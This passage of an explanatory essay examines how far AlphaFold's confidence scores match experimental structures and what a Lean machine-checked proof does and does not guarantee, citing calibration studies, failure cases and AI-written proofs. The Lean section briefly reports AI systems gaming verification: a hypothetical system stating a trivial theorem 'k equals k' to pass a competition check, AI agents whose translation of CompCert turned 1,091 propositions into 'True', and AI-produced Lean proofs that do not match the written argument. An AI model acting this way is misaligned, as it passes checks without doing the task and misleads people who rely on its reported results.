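Unlike adversarial attacks, consistency checks can also provide some evidence about ordinary use. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 positions at random from professional games, flips each one, and finds that the engine's two evaluations differ by at least 0.15 in 200 of the pairs. Then in about 2 per cent of such pairs, at least one evaluation is wrong by 0.075 or more. The true error rate could be much higher, because the check misses every error that appears in both versions.

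## Comparing AlphaFold's confidence scores with experiment

Biologists can check AlphaFold's confidence scores against protein structures determined in the laboratory, whereas chess and Go players lack a measurement that doesn't come from a similar program. The parts of a prediction with high confidence scores have usually proved accurate. Most of the known exceptions involve proteins that change shape, bind to something, have no fixed shape, or carry mutations.

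### What the scores estimate

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues, and AlphaFold gives each residue a pLDDT score. This estimates the residue's lDDT (local distance difference test), a score that compares a prediction with a known structure. To calculate a residue's lDDT, a program lists its neighbours in the known structure, usually those within 15 ångström, and measures the distance to each. It then finds the share of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångström, and averages the four shares. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 12 of the distances right to within 0.5 ångström, 16 to within 1, 19 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. The shares are 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent, so the lDDT is about 84.

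AlphaFold learned to predict lDDT during training. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (Cazals and Sarti, 2026) explains that a separate part of the network takes the 384 numbers that represent each residue and estimates the predicted structure's lDDT against the crystal structure. A new protein has no crystal structure, so AlphaFold reports the estimate, as pLDDT. A pLDDT of 90 means that about 90 per cent of the distances around the residue should be right, averaged over the four tolerances, not that the residue has a 90 per cent chance of being in the right place.

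AlphaFold's developers divide the scores into four bands. Above 90, they expect even the side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the protein's backbone, to point the right way about 80 per cent of the time. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is generally right. Scores from 50 to 70 indicate low confidence, and scores below 50 indicate very low confidence. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) warn that long stretches below 50, which look like loose ribbons, should be read as a prediction that the region has no fixed shape, not as a structure.

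The PAE for a pair of residues, A and B, is the expected distance between the predicted and true positions of B when the predicted structure is aligned with the true one at A.

### Two good domains in an unknown arrangement

Many proteins consist of several domains, compact units that fold largely on their own. Suppose a protein has two domains joined by a loose linker, and AlphaFold gives nearly every residue in both a pLDDT of about 93. The PAE is about 2 ångström for two residues in the same domain and 25 for residues in different domains. A laboratory solves the structure and finds that both domains have the predicted shape, but the second is rotated 60 degrees from its predicted orientation about a hinge in the linker. If the centre of that domain is 30 ångström from the hinge, it is 2 × 30 × sin 30° = 30 ångström from its predicted position.

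The pLDDT of 93 was still right, because a residue inside the second domain has nearly all its neighbours in the same domain. Those distances are unchanged, so its lDDT stays high. The PAE of 25 correctly indicated that the arrangement of the domains was uncertain. A biologist could use this prediction to study a pocket within either domain, but she should not draw conclusions from a groove between the two. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which describes the public collection of predictions, also recommends using pLDDT to judge confidence within a single domain.

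A high PAE can also mean that the domains move freely and have no fixed arrangement to predict. The score doesn't distinguish this from a fixed arrangement that AlphaFold failed to find.

AlphaFold also reports pTM, a single score for the whole structure. pTM estimates the TM-score, which measures how similar two structures are in overall shape on a scale from 0 to 1. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the estimated and actual scores on 151 long protein chains. But *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* cites a group that found the wrong domain orientation, meaning that parts of the protein were misplaced relative to each other, in up to a third of models with a pTM above 0.8.

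### The calibration test of 2021

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, tested pLDDT on 10,215 protein chains. Laboratories had published these structures after April 2018, when AlphaFold's training data ended. For each of 2,756,569 residues, the researchers compared the pLDDT with the actual lDDT. The straight line that best fits the results is

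actual lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9.

On average, then, residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an lDDT of about 89, and those with a pLDDT of 70 had an lDDT just under 70. This is very close to perfect calibration, as defined earlier.

Individual residues varied much more. The correlation between pLDDT and the accuracy score was 0.73, so pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy between residues (0.73² ≈ 0.53). It is useful for separating good regions from bad ones but is a weaker guide to any single residue.

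Although the researchers removed similar chains within the test set, they kept chains that resembled older proteins in the training data, which also favoured AlphaFold. The test is still fair for a biologist who studies a common type of protein, since that protein will have known relatives too. The result gives less assurance about a protein unlike any whose structure laboratories have solved.

### Solving crystals with a prediction

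X-ray crystallographers measure how a protein crystal scatters X-rays, but these measurements lack some of the information needed to map the protein's electrons. In molecular replacement, they recover the missing information by fitting a similar structure into the crystal data. This works best when the similar structure is within one or two ångström of the real one over about half its length, so molecular replacement is a practical test of whether a predicted structure is close enough to be useful.

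In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023) used AlphaFold's predictions to try to solve 215 structures that laboratories had published over about six months from December 2021. The laboratories had solved them with an additional kind of X-ray measurement, which crystallographers typically use when they expect molecular replacement to fail. The researchers ignored that measurement, removed all residues with a pLDDT below 70 from the predictions, and ran an automatic procedure.

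The procedure found a position for the prediction in 208 of the 215 crystals, but in 21 of those the final map matched the published structure poorly. That left 187 successful analyses, or 87 per cent, by the researchers' own threshold. The confidence scores were a good guide to which analyses would succeed. In the successful cases, an average of 90 per cent of the residues had scored at least 70, compared with 50 per cent in the failures.

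A crystallographer can usually recognise a failure without knowing the true structure. The free R value measures how badly her model disagrees with X-ray data she set aside while building it. Its median was 0.30 in the successful cases. In most failures, the free R value was above 0.5, the fit was very weak when the program first placed the prediction, or both were true. Once she has the crystal data, she can therefore largely check AlphaFold's prediction, and she can use it without first deciding how much to trust AlphaFold.

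### How often high scores are wrong

A prediction can be good enough for molecular replacement and still have errors that matter. To look for such errors, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's original predictions with 102 of the electron density maps from that work, in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. The procedure that made these maps used AlphaFold's predictions but not the published structures, so any bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold.

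The published structures fitted the electron density maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56, so AlphaFold was not usually right where the two disagreed. In an enzyme from corals, for example, AlphaFold gave confidence scores above 90 to six consecutive residues, but their predicted positions missed the electron density that the published structure matched closely.

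The table shows how far each residue's predicted position was from the published one after the researchers superimposed the two structures. The last row compares pairs of laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystals.

| pLDDT | Median error (ångström) | Off by more than 2 ångström |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
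| Same protein, different crystal | 0.3 | 5% |

Errors increase steadily as the score falls, as they should. pLDDT measures something different from the errors in the table, so the figure of 10 per cent for the top band does not show that AlphaFold is overconfident. In the two-domain example, every residue in the second domain would be far from its predicted position, although its pLDDT was right. Terwilliger and colleagues consider their results consistent with the developers' estimates of AlphaFold's accuracy.

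It is still an error for the biologist. In the earlier example, a one-week test was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above about 3.8 per cent. If her project depends on the exact position of a residue, she should test that position even if the residue scores above 90.

Side chains need particular care because drugs and other small molecules usually touch them. The researchers transferred each predicted side chain onto the published backbone, so that a shifted domain would not be counted as a side-chain error. Among residues that scored at least 70, 20 per cent of the side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of laboratory structures, these figures were 6 and 2 per cent. If errors were independent, a pocket lined by ten residues would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one side chain contradicting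 the map (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Residues that the original papers had singled out for discussion, often because of their function, were wrong at about the same rate (53 of 733).

These 102 proteins were probably easier to predict than most. The researchers chose maps with a free R value of 0.30 or lower, so they kept the cases where the AlphaFold-based procedure had worked best. AlphaFold gave 86 per cent of the residues in the sample a confidence score above 90, compared with 36 per cent of all residues in human proteins.

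### Proteins that nobody has measured

All these tests required an experimentally solved structure. The 2021 test included only structures with a resolution better than 3.5 ångström, and left out those solved by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution. Even in a solved structure, researchers can calculate lDDT only for residues whose positions the experiment determined. Calibration is therefore well established for proteins, and parts of proteins, that are rigid enough to crystallise or image.

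Biologists mostly consult AlphaFold about proteins that have no laboratory structure. In 2021, laboratory structures covered 17 per cent of the residues in human proteins, while AlphaFold gave 58 per cent a pLDDT confidence score above 70. So for at least 41 per cent of residues, AlphaFold made a confident prediction that nobody could check against a laboratory structure of that part of the protein. Many of these proteins have close relatives with known structures, which makes the predictions more credible.

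Cross-linking experiments also provide a partial check. Chemists join residues that are close together inside a cell, then identify the joined pairs. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a study of human cells in which high-confidence AlphaFold models were consistent with 92 per cent of the links within proteins that had no laboratory structure, compared with 89 to 99 per cent for laboratory structures. In a study of proteins from a single-celled organism, the links that contradicted the models tended to be between domains or in regions with low scores. These results are reassuring, but a cross-link only shows that two residues were close enough to be joined, so it can't confirm fine detail.

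Kovalevskiy and colleagues discuss a comparison of AlphaFold's models with published NMR structures for 904 human proteins. On a measure of fit to the NMR data, AlphaFold's model scored significantly better for 30 per cent of the proteins, and the NMR structure scored better for 2 per cent. NMR structures are often less precise than crystal structures, so AlphaFold can be more accurate than the experiment a biologist might use to check it.

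### Regions with no fixed shape

Some proteins, or parts of them, never settle into one shape. Biologists call these regions disordered, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that they contain 37 to 50 per cent of the residues in human proteins. A low pLDDT score from AlphaFold is a good indicator of disorder. On a standard test, a randomly chosen disordered residue has a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90 per cent of the time.

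A region can also get a low score because it folds only when it attaches to another protein. In one structure that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues examined, AlphaFold predicted a chain's compact domain well but mispredicted most of the long stretch that lies against its partners. That stretch had low scores, so users could tell that the prediction there might be wrong. More generally, AlphaFold was much less accurate on chains that make a large share of their contacts with other proteins.

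A confident prediction of structure in a disordered region is harder to spot. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) audited the database of predictions by counting how many residues lie within 10 ångströms of each residue. Proteins with a normal compact fold have a characteristic pattern of counts. Many predictions for human proteins have a looser pattern that is almost absent from laboratory structures. Only 32 of 73,169 laboratory structures of human proteins fall in the most crowded part of this looser pattern, and all 32 are NMR structures of very small proteins.

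They then looked at 273 proteins with regions that experiments had shown to be disordered. For some kinds of packing, AlphaFold had predicted a regular structure for as many as 80 per cent of the disordered residues, mostly as long helices. Some of these helices may really form when the region binds to a partner. But a biologist who saw a helix with a high score would have no reason to suspect that the region was disordered when unbound.

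Sarti and Cazals also built their own score to detect implausible structures. In 3,711 of 23,393 predictions for human proteins (about 16 per cent), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but scored poorly on the new measure. These results are useful as a list of predictions to inspect, but they don't give an error rate for AlphaFold, because the researchers trained their score partly on examples that they had labelled as implausible by their own geometric rules. They say that the score still needs testing on newly solved structures.

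The same researchers' other audit, by Cazals and Sarti, examines how scores vary along a protein. Their program adds residues one at a time, from the highest pLDDT to the lowest, and records how connected stretches form and merge. A protein with uniform confidence produces a different pattern from one that mixes high- and low-confidence regions, even if their average scores are the same. In a human smell receptor, the program identified a stretch of 29 residues with a typical pLDDT of about 79, which a separate program classified as disordered. The two results can't both be right, so a biologist working on that stretch should look for other evidence.

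### Proteins with more than one shape

AlphaFold normally returns one structure for each sequence, although some proteins switch between two quite different folds. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2, on standard settings, tends to predict only the dominant fold. An accurate prediction with a justified confidence score can therefore leave a biologist unaware of the fold that matters for her question.

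Researchers can sometimes obtain the second shape by changing AlphaFold's input. Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold uses related sequences, because residues that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact. Using fewer related sequences weakens the evidence for the dominant shape, and other shapes may appear. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) combined more than 280,000 models from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3, but achieved a success rate of only 35 per cent on one set of fold-switching proteins.

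Even when the second shape is among the models, the confidence scores don't help to find it. *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes*, which covers 93 such proteins, reports that choosing the most confident predictions tends to remove the alternative shapes. A biologist who generated hundreds of models and kept only the highest-scoring ones would probably discard the second shape.

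Chakravarty and colleagues also concluded that AlphaFold had memorised some of the alternative shapes from its training data. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* tested this idea with CFold, a version of the network not trained on the alternative shapes of seven of the eight proteins tested. The paper also attributes some of AlphaFold's successes to the training data. These successes therefore give little reason to expect AlphaFold to find an alternative shape that no laboratory has seen.

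### Mutated proteins

Biologists often want to know what will happen if they change a protein. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced 5 to 70 per cent of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage, such as large, water-attracting residues in place of small, water-repelling ones. On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins with 40 per cent of their residues changed.

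AlphaFold 3's overall confidence fell slowly as the mutations accumulated. It averaged 0.73 with 5 per cent of the residues changed and 0.62 with 20 per cent, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. A user relying on that threshold would have accepted many badly damaged sequences.

Feldman and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with one another and did not make the mutated proteins, so nobody knows how many would have lost their shape, though most of them probably would have after such extreme changes. They had better evidence for 15 fold-switching proteins, because earlier experiments had identified mutations that change the shape. AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original shape for these mutants.

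This may be partly because a mutated protein still resembles its natural relatives, so AlphaFold receives much the same evolutionary evidence from related sequences as before. ESMFold, which predicts structures without a set of related sequences, changed its predictions much more between 20 and 40 per cent mutation, but the new predictions weren't necessarily right.

AlphaFold's predictions can also change too much in response to small changes in a protein's sequence. Sarti and Cazals cite work in which researchers searched for harmful changes and found that altering only five residues could produce a drastically different structure, often with similar confidence. In both kinds of test, the confidence score was of little use as a warning.

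### Bound molecules

AlphaFold 2 doesn't model small molecules, metal ions or chemical modifications, so its scores can't reflect their effects. AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs predict a protein together with the molecules bound to it. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of small molecules within 2 ångström of their true position without being given the binding sites, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method.

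Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs change their predictions when binding should become impossible. They first used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP. ATP is strongly negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. When they replaced every residue in the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side chain, all four programs still put ATP in the same place. When they instead filled the site with bulky, water-repelling residues, the predictions changed somewhat but still favoured the original pocket. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

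They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. The table gives the results for those with a confidence score above 80.

| Binding site | Small molecule within 2 ångström of its original position |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% |
| Disrupted in one of three ways | 42–52% |

The researchers judged from the chemistry that the altered sites would not bind their molecules, but they did not measure binding, and a few sites might still bind weakly. Those few could hardly explain why about half of the predictions stayed the same. These programs place the molecule somewhere whether or not it binds, so a low confidence score is the main warning a user could get, and the programs often did not give one.

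This is a clear case of distribution shift. AlphaFold 3 was trained on real complexes, and in almost all of them the molecule sits in a pocket that suits it. The model can therefore do well on natural proteins by recognising the pocket, without representing the forces that hold the molecule there. A chemist can expect a good answer about where a familiar kind of molecule binds, but the prediction and its confidence score are both poor evidence of whether a mutation will stop it from binding.

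### How structural biologists use the scores

Crystallographers have built the confidence scores into their software. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe how the two main packages, Phenix and CCP4, remove low-scoring residues from a prediction and convert the remaining scores into estimates of how uncertain each position is. The packages can also use PAE to split a protein into domains, so that an error in how the domains are arranged doesn't spoil the fit of each one. According to *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, users can then check the model with Phenix's validation tools and correct problems by hand.

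*Activity and Crystal Structure of the Adherent-Invasive Escherichia coli Tle3/Tli3 T6SS Effector/Immunity Complex* describes a typical case. The team's project on a bacterial toxin and the protein that neutralises it had stalled. When AlphaFold 2 came out, they obtained predictions with confidence scores mostly above 80, removed the poorly predicted loops and tried molecular replacement. The first attempt placed four copies of the toxin in the crystal data and the second placed three more. They built the rest from there. The final model had eight copies of the complex and a free R value of 26.8 per cent.

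Researchers who use electron microscopes instead of crystals work in much the same way. In *Refinement of AlphaFold2 models against experimental and hybrid cryo-EM density maps*, Alshammari, Wriggers and colleagues (2022) trimmed the predictions for 13 proteins, fitted them into microscope maps and adjusted them to match. With maps sharper than 4.5 ångström, all 13 predictions became more accurate. With maps blurred to 6 ångström, 8 did, and at 8 ångström only 3 did. Blurred maps can show where a domain belongs but are less useful for correcting the details within it.

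Biologists also use predictions to decide which experiments to do. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a team studying midnolin, which helps cells destroy certain proteins. AlphaFold predicted that midnolin binds to a short strand of its target. The team altered or deleted that strand in several targets, and midnolin no longer bound to them. The experiment could have refuted the prediction, so its result is much better evidence for the prediction than a high confidence score.

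In protein design, researchers use the scores to choose which proteins to make. One team kept only designs in which the average PAE between the new protein and its target was below 10 ångström. Depending on the target, this multiplied the share of designs that worked by eight to 30. This is consistent with the tests on mutated proteins, because a score can be good at sorting thousands of candidates and still be wrong about many of them. The designers made and tested the selected proteins anyway, so a wrong score meant one failed candidate.

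Biologists sometimes have good reason to ignore a low score. *Whole genome structural predictions reveal hidden diversity in putative oxidative enzymes* describes a search for fungal enzymes that break down plant material. pLDDT applies to each region of a protein separately, and enzymes that a cell releases often have a disordered piece at one end that lowers the average. The researchers therefore kept proteins with a low average pLDDT. One candidate averaged only 62, and a fixed cut-off would have excluded it, but its core closely matched that of a known enzyme.

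AlphaFold's predictions can also expose mistakes in experimental structures. Kovalevskiy and colleagues mention a published microscope structure whose researchers appear to have assigned residues to the wrong positions along the chain. A model rebuilt with the help of AlphaFold's prediction agreed well with the same experimental map, which provided independent evidence for the prediction over the published interpretation.

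These examples come from published papers, which favour successful projects and careful users. There seems to be no survey of how often biologists misread the scores, or of how many projects failed because somebody trusted a bad prediction. *Challenges in bridging the gap between protein structure prediction and functional interpretation* says that new users need training in both pLDDT and PAE, especially as predicted structures spread to fields that rarely used structures before. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, which describes an undergraduate course, wrongly says that lDDT doesn't require a reference structure. It does, although the two structures don't have to be superimposed. A student who misses this could easily mistake pLDDT for a measurement, when it is AlphaFold's estimate of the lDDT score its prediction would get if compared with an experimental structure.

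## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Lean either accepts a whole proof or rejects it, so a mathematician who has a proof in Lean doesn't need confidence scores like AlphaFold's. But she does need to know exactly which statement the proof proves and what it assumes.

Mathematicians turned to proof assistants partly because some proofs had become too long for people to check. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its 1976 proof used a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement packs equal spheres more tightly than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* reports that after four years, twelve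 referees said they were 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took from January 2003 to August 2014.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists both results and Fermat's Last Theorem among the theorems that now have formal proofs. Formal proofs have also become much quicker to produce. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, and that AI did the work in 11 days.

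On 12 November 2026 Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the theorem written in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary language, does the code compile, does the code prove that theorem, and does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel, the small core program that makes the final check?

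### One theorem from English to the kernel

Consider the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, which *Lean*, a presentation on de Moura's website, uses as an example. Somebody first has to define "odd". The presentation calls a natural number *n* odd if there is a natural number *k* with

*n* = 2*k* + 1.

The formal statement is then that for every natural number *n*, if *n* is odd, so is *n* × *n*.

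To prove this, somebody has to produce a suitable *k* for the square. Since

(2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1,

the number 2*k*² + 2*k* works. For example, 7 is 2 × 3 + 1, so *k* is 3. The formula gives 24, and 2 × 24 + 1 is indeed 49.

A person writing a proof in Lean gives short commands, called tactics, instead of writing out every logical step. A large program called the elaborator expands these into a complete proof in a much simpler language, and the kernel then checks that proof. If the elaborator makes a mistake in the proof, the kernel should reject it. The kernel also rejects people's incorrect proofs. In the presentation's example, someone claims that 3 is odd and offers 2 as the value of *k* in 3 = 2*k* + 1. Lean reports an error, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

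| Step | Result | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Define "odd" | *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some natural number *k* | Somebody's judgement that this is what "odd" means |
| State the theorem | If *n* is odd, so is *n* × *n* | Somebody's judgement that this matches the English |
| Write the proof | A few tactics, from a person or an AI system | Nothing, because the kernel checks the result |
| Expand the proof | A complete proof in a simple language | Very little, although the elaborator also interprets the notation in the statement |
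| Check the proof | Accepted or rejected | The kernel, the computer it runs on and Lean's axioms |

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the kernel as the only component that provides mathematical certainty. The kernel covers only one step of the process, and users have to validate everything before and after that step by other means.

### Does the statement say what people mean?

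The kernel can't compare a formal statement with the English one, because it only receives the formal one. Suppose someone had defined odd numbers by *n* = 2*k* − 1, a formula people also use. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 × 0 − 1 is 0, and 0 would count as odd. The theorem about squares would still be true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. A reviewer could detect the mistake by testing the definition on simple cases, such as by trying to prove that 0 is not odd.

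Even the presentation's version doesn't cover −3, because it applies only to natural numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists missing conditions and the use of natural numbers in problems about integers as typical errors. Some errors make a theorem vacuous, meaning nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every odd number divisible by 2 is prime, because no odd number is divisible by 2.

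*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents translated CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. The first audit of the whole project found that 1,091 propositions had become simply "True", which is trivial to prove. A theorem could therefore keep its name and pass Lean's check while stating nothing about the compiler. The team reconstructed the propositions before relying on later checks.

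*CompCert4Lean* reports that 4,908 statements and certificates were eventually accepted as targets for proof, only 170 of which were already complete. It describes accepting them as an engineering judgement that leaves some risk. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each target would need about 409 hours, or ten working weeks. Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking a proof, but a large project can still have more statements than one person can review carefully.

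Developers therefore automate part of the review. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) started with 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science and kept 221 formal statements that compiled and passed automated checks of their meaning. It still recommends that experts audit these 221. The AI agents tested on them produced no accepted proofs. The problems may be hard, but a mistranslated statement can also be false and therefore impossible to prove, and failed attempts don't show which explanation is right.

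Automated reviewers also have biases. *Sage* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a formal statement matches the original, and counts a success only when repeated judgements all agree. Its judgements tend to favour statements that include the answer. The task of finding the smallest number with some property can then become one of confirming that the number is 12, which may be much easier. *Sage* therefore checks separately for leaked answers.

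The original English statement may also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and flagged 18 (about 8 per cent) because they were either false as written or missing context lost during extraction. A faithful translation of a false statement has no proof. If a translator corrects the statement without saying so, Lean may accept a proof of a theorem that differs from the one in the book.

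*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) gives a checklist for comparing statements line by line in a project on a result in quantum computing. The checklist classes a statement as unfaithful if it has extra conditions, a weaker conclusion or changed quantifiers, such as "there is" in place of "for every". It allows an added condition that appears mathematically necessary, because papers often leave such conditions unstated.

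*LeanMarathon* (2026) makes this comparison before large-scale proving begins. Its reviewing agent compares the target theorem, the version in the project plan and the Lean statement, but can't edit the plan. If the main theorem is wrong, every lemma the system then proves for it is wasted work. An early check also protects readers, who may pay less attention to the statement once they hear Lean has accepted the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a valid proof of the wrong statement as worse than no proof.

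These tools can find many mistakes, but a person still has to decide what the theorem should say. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), Chow, Liao and Qin describe an AI-assisted project with about 1.9 million lines of Lean. They argue that people can't review such proofs line by line and should concentrate on the definitions and statements. A reader can skip most of the code but needs to know enough geometry to tell whether the Lean definition of positive Ricci curvature, a condition on how a space curves, is the usual one.

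### Does the code compile?

Compiling is the easiest of Buzzard's tests to run, but a successful result can mean very little. In the CompCert project, the file that was supposed to build everything imported none of the translated modules, and the build succeeded because Lean compiled only that file. The audit that found the empty propositions also found this problem, and the team then restored the full build.

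Lean also compiles unfinished proofs. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will issue a warning but let her continue. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean, demonstrates this with the theorem that 2 equals 2. The feature is useful because mathematicians often want to plan a long proof before filling in the details.

A placeholder does more harm inside a definition. *Sage* gives the example of a system that introduces a number *k* without specifying its value and then states a trivial theorem about it. If a competition problem asks for a number, the system could call it *k* and prove that *k* equals *k*. A reader who looked only at the proof would find it complete. *Sage* removes the comments from the code, counts the remaining placeholders, and disqualifies any code with more than one. The one it allows is for the main theorem or definition that the system still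 has to complete.

### Does it prove that statement?

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier results it relies on. A "sorry" anywhere in that chain appears in the list, as does any axiom the author has added. For their main theorem, Chow and colleagues report only Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematics in Lean uses. They warn that anyone who replaces a missing argument with their own axiom still has to justify that axiom.

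The list would not expose the bad definition of odd numbers, because 2*k* − 1 needs no unusual axiom. To guard against altered definitions, a user can write the statement herself, or take it from a library that many people have reviewed, and then compare it with what the code proves. According to Torres, Buzzard recommends a program called comparator for this. If a user supplies the theorem about odd squares with the right definition, and an AI system returns a proof of a theorem with the same wording but a different definition of "odd", comparator should reject it. Comparator will not catch a mistake in the user's own definition, because the two versions will match.

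Buzzard recommends comparator's stricter mode to guard against kernel bugs as well. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug could let Lean accept a false theorem, so users also run important proofs through independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. They did this for a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that November.

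### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the help of a language model. Porto (2026) reports in *Beyond Correctness* that a computer algebra program can verify the counterexample in seconds.

The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. For example, the map

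*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*)

has an inverse that also uses polynomials: given the output (*u*, *v*), the input was (*u* − *v*², *v*). Mathematicians can test a map by calculating its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For *F*, it is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 everywhere. The conjecture said that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse.

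A reader can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Both calculations are needed. For example, the map (*x*², *y*) sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point, but it doesn't refute the conjecture because its determinant, 2*x*, isn't constant.

A reader can do all this without knowing how the language model found the formula or how often it makes mistakes. Within hours, people had also formalised the counterexample in Lean and in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They used a formal statement of the conjecture that somebody had registered beforehand, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the answer. But for a result this short, the formal proof adds little to the calculation.

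### Theorems from AxiomProver

Most theorems have no such shortcut. In *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) tested AxiomProver, an AI system from Axiom Math, on a new theorem about prime numbers. They gave it the statement in ordinary mathematical language and specified a version of Lean. AxiomProver returned a formal statement and a proof of about 3,500 lines, which Lean accepted.

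AxiomProver wrote both the formal statement and the proof, so a reader who wants to rely on the theorem should compare the formal statement with the English one, which she can do without reading the 3,500 lines. The machine check covers only the main theorem. Chen and colleagues also draw several consequences from it, using deep theorems that they cite from the literature and did not ask AxiomProver to prove. A reader has to trust those theorems as she would any other cited result.

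The main theorem of *ABC Implies That Ramanujan's Tau Function Misses Almost All Primes* (Angdinata, Chen and colleagues, 2026) depends on unproved assumptions. The researchers told AxiomProver to assume the abc conjecture, a claim about sums of whole numbers, and a proposition that the mathematician Xiong had published. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from these two assumptions. If the abc conjecture is false, the proof is still valid but gives no reason to believe the theorem. The formal version of Xiong's proposition also needs checking, because a mistake that made it stronger than the original could let AxiomProver prove something that doesn't follow from the original.

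Xiong read the first draft and pointed out that the researchers could use a stronger form of the proposition. This improved their bound on how many primes up to *X* the function can produce, from roughly *X* to the power 0.9 to *X* to the power 0.59. Checking the proof in Lean couldn't have revealed this improvement, because a theorem can be correct even when a stronger one is possible.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

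OpenAI's October 2026 release is much harder to assess. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned that the results without them might contain errors. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, puts the number of manuscripts at 719, and Torres cites a count of 377 results.

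Readers of the manuscripts without Lean proofs face the problem Kontorovich described when he imagined an AI system writing 100 papers a day. If one in 100 of the 722 manuscripts were wrong, a reader would have no quick way to find the seven or so with errors. A Lean proof helps only if somebody has asked Buzzard's questions about it. When he posted them, five weeks after the release, nobody had yet run the tests on many of the results.

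A valid Lean proof may also fail to support the accompanying manuscript. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Torres describes a 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof can replace a faulty step with a different argument. Lean may then confirm the theorem even though the written argument is wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the written argument's method.

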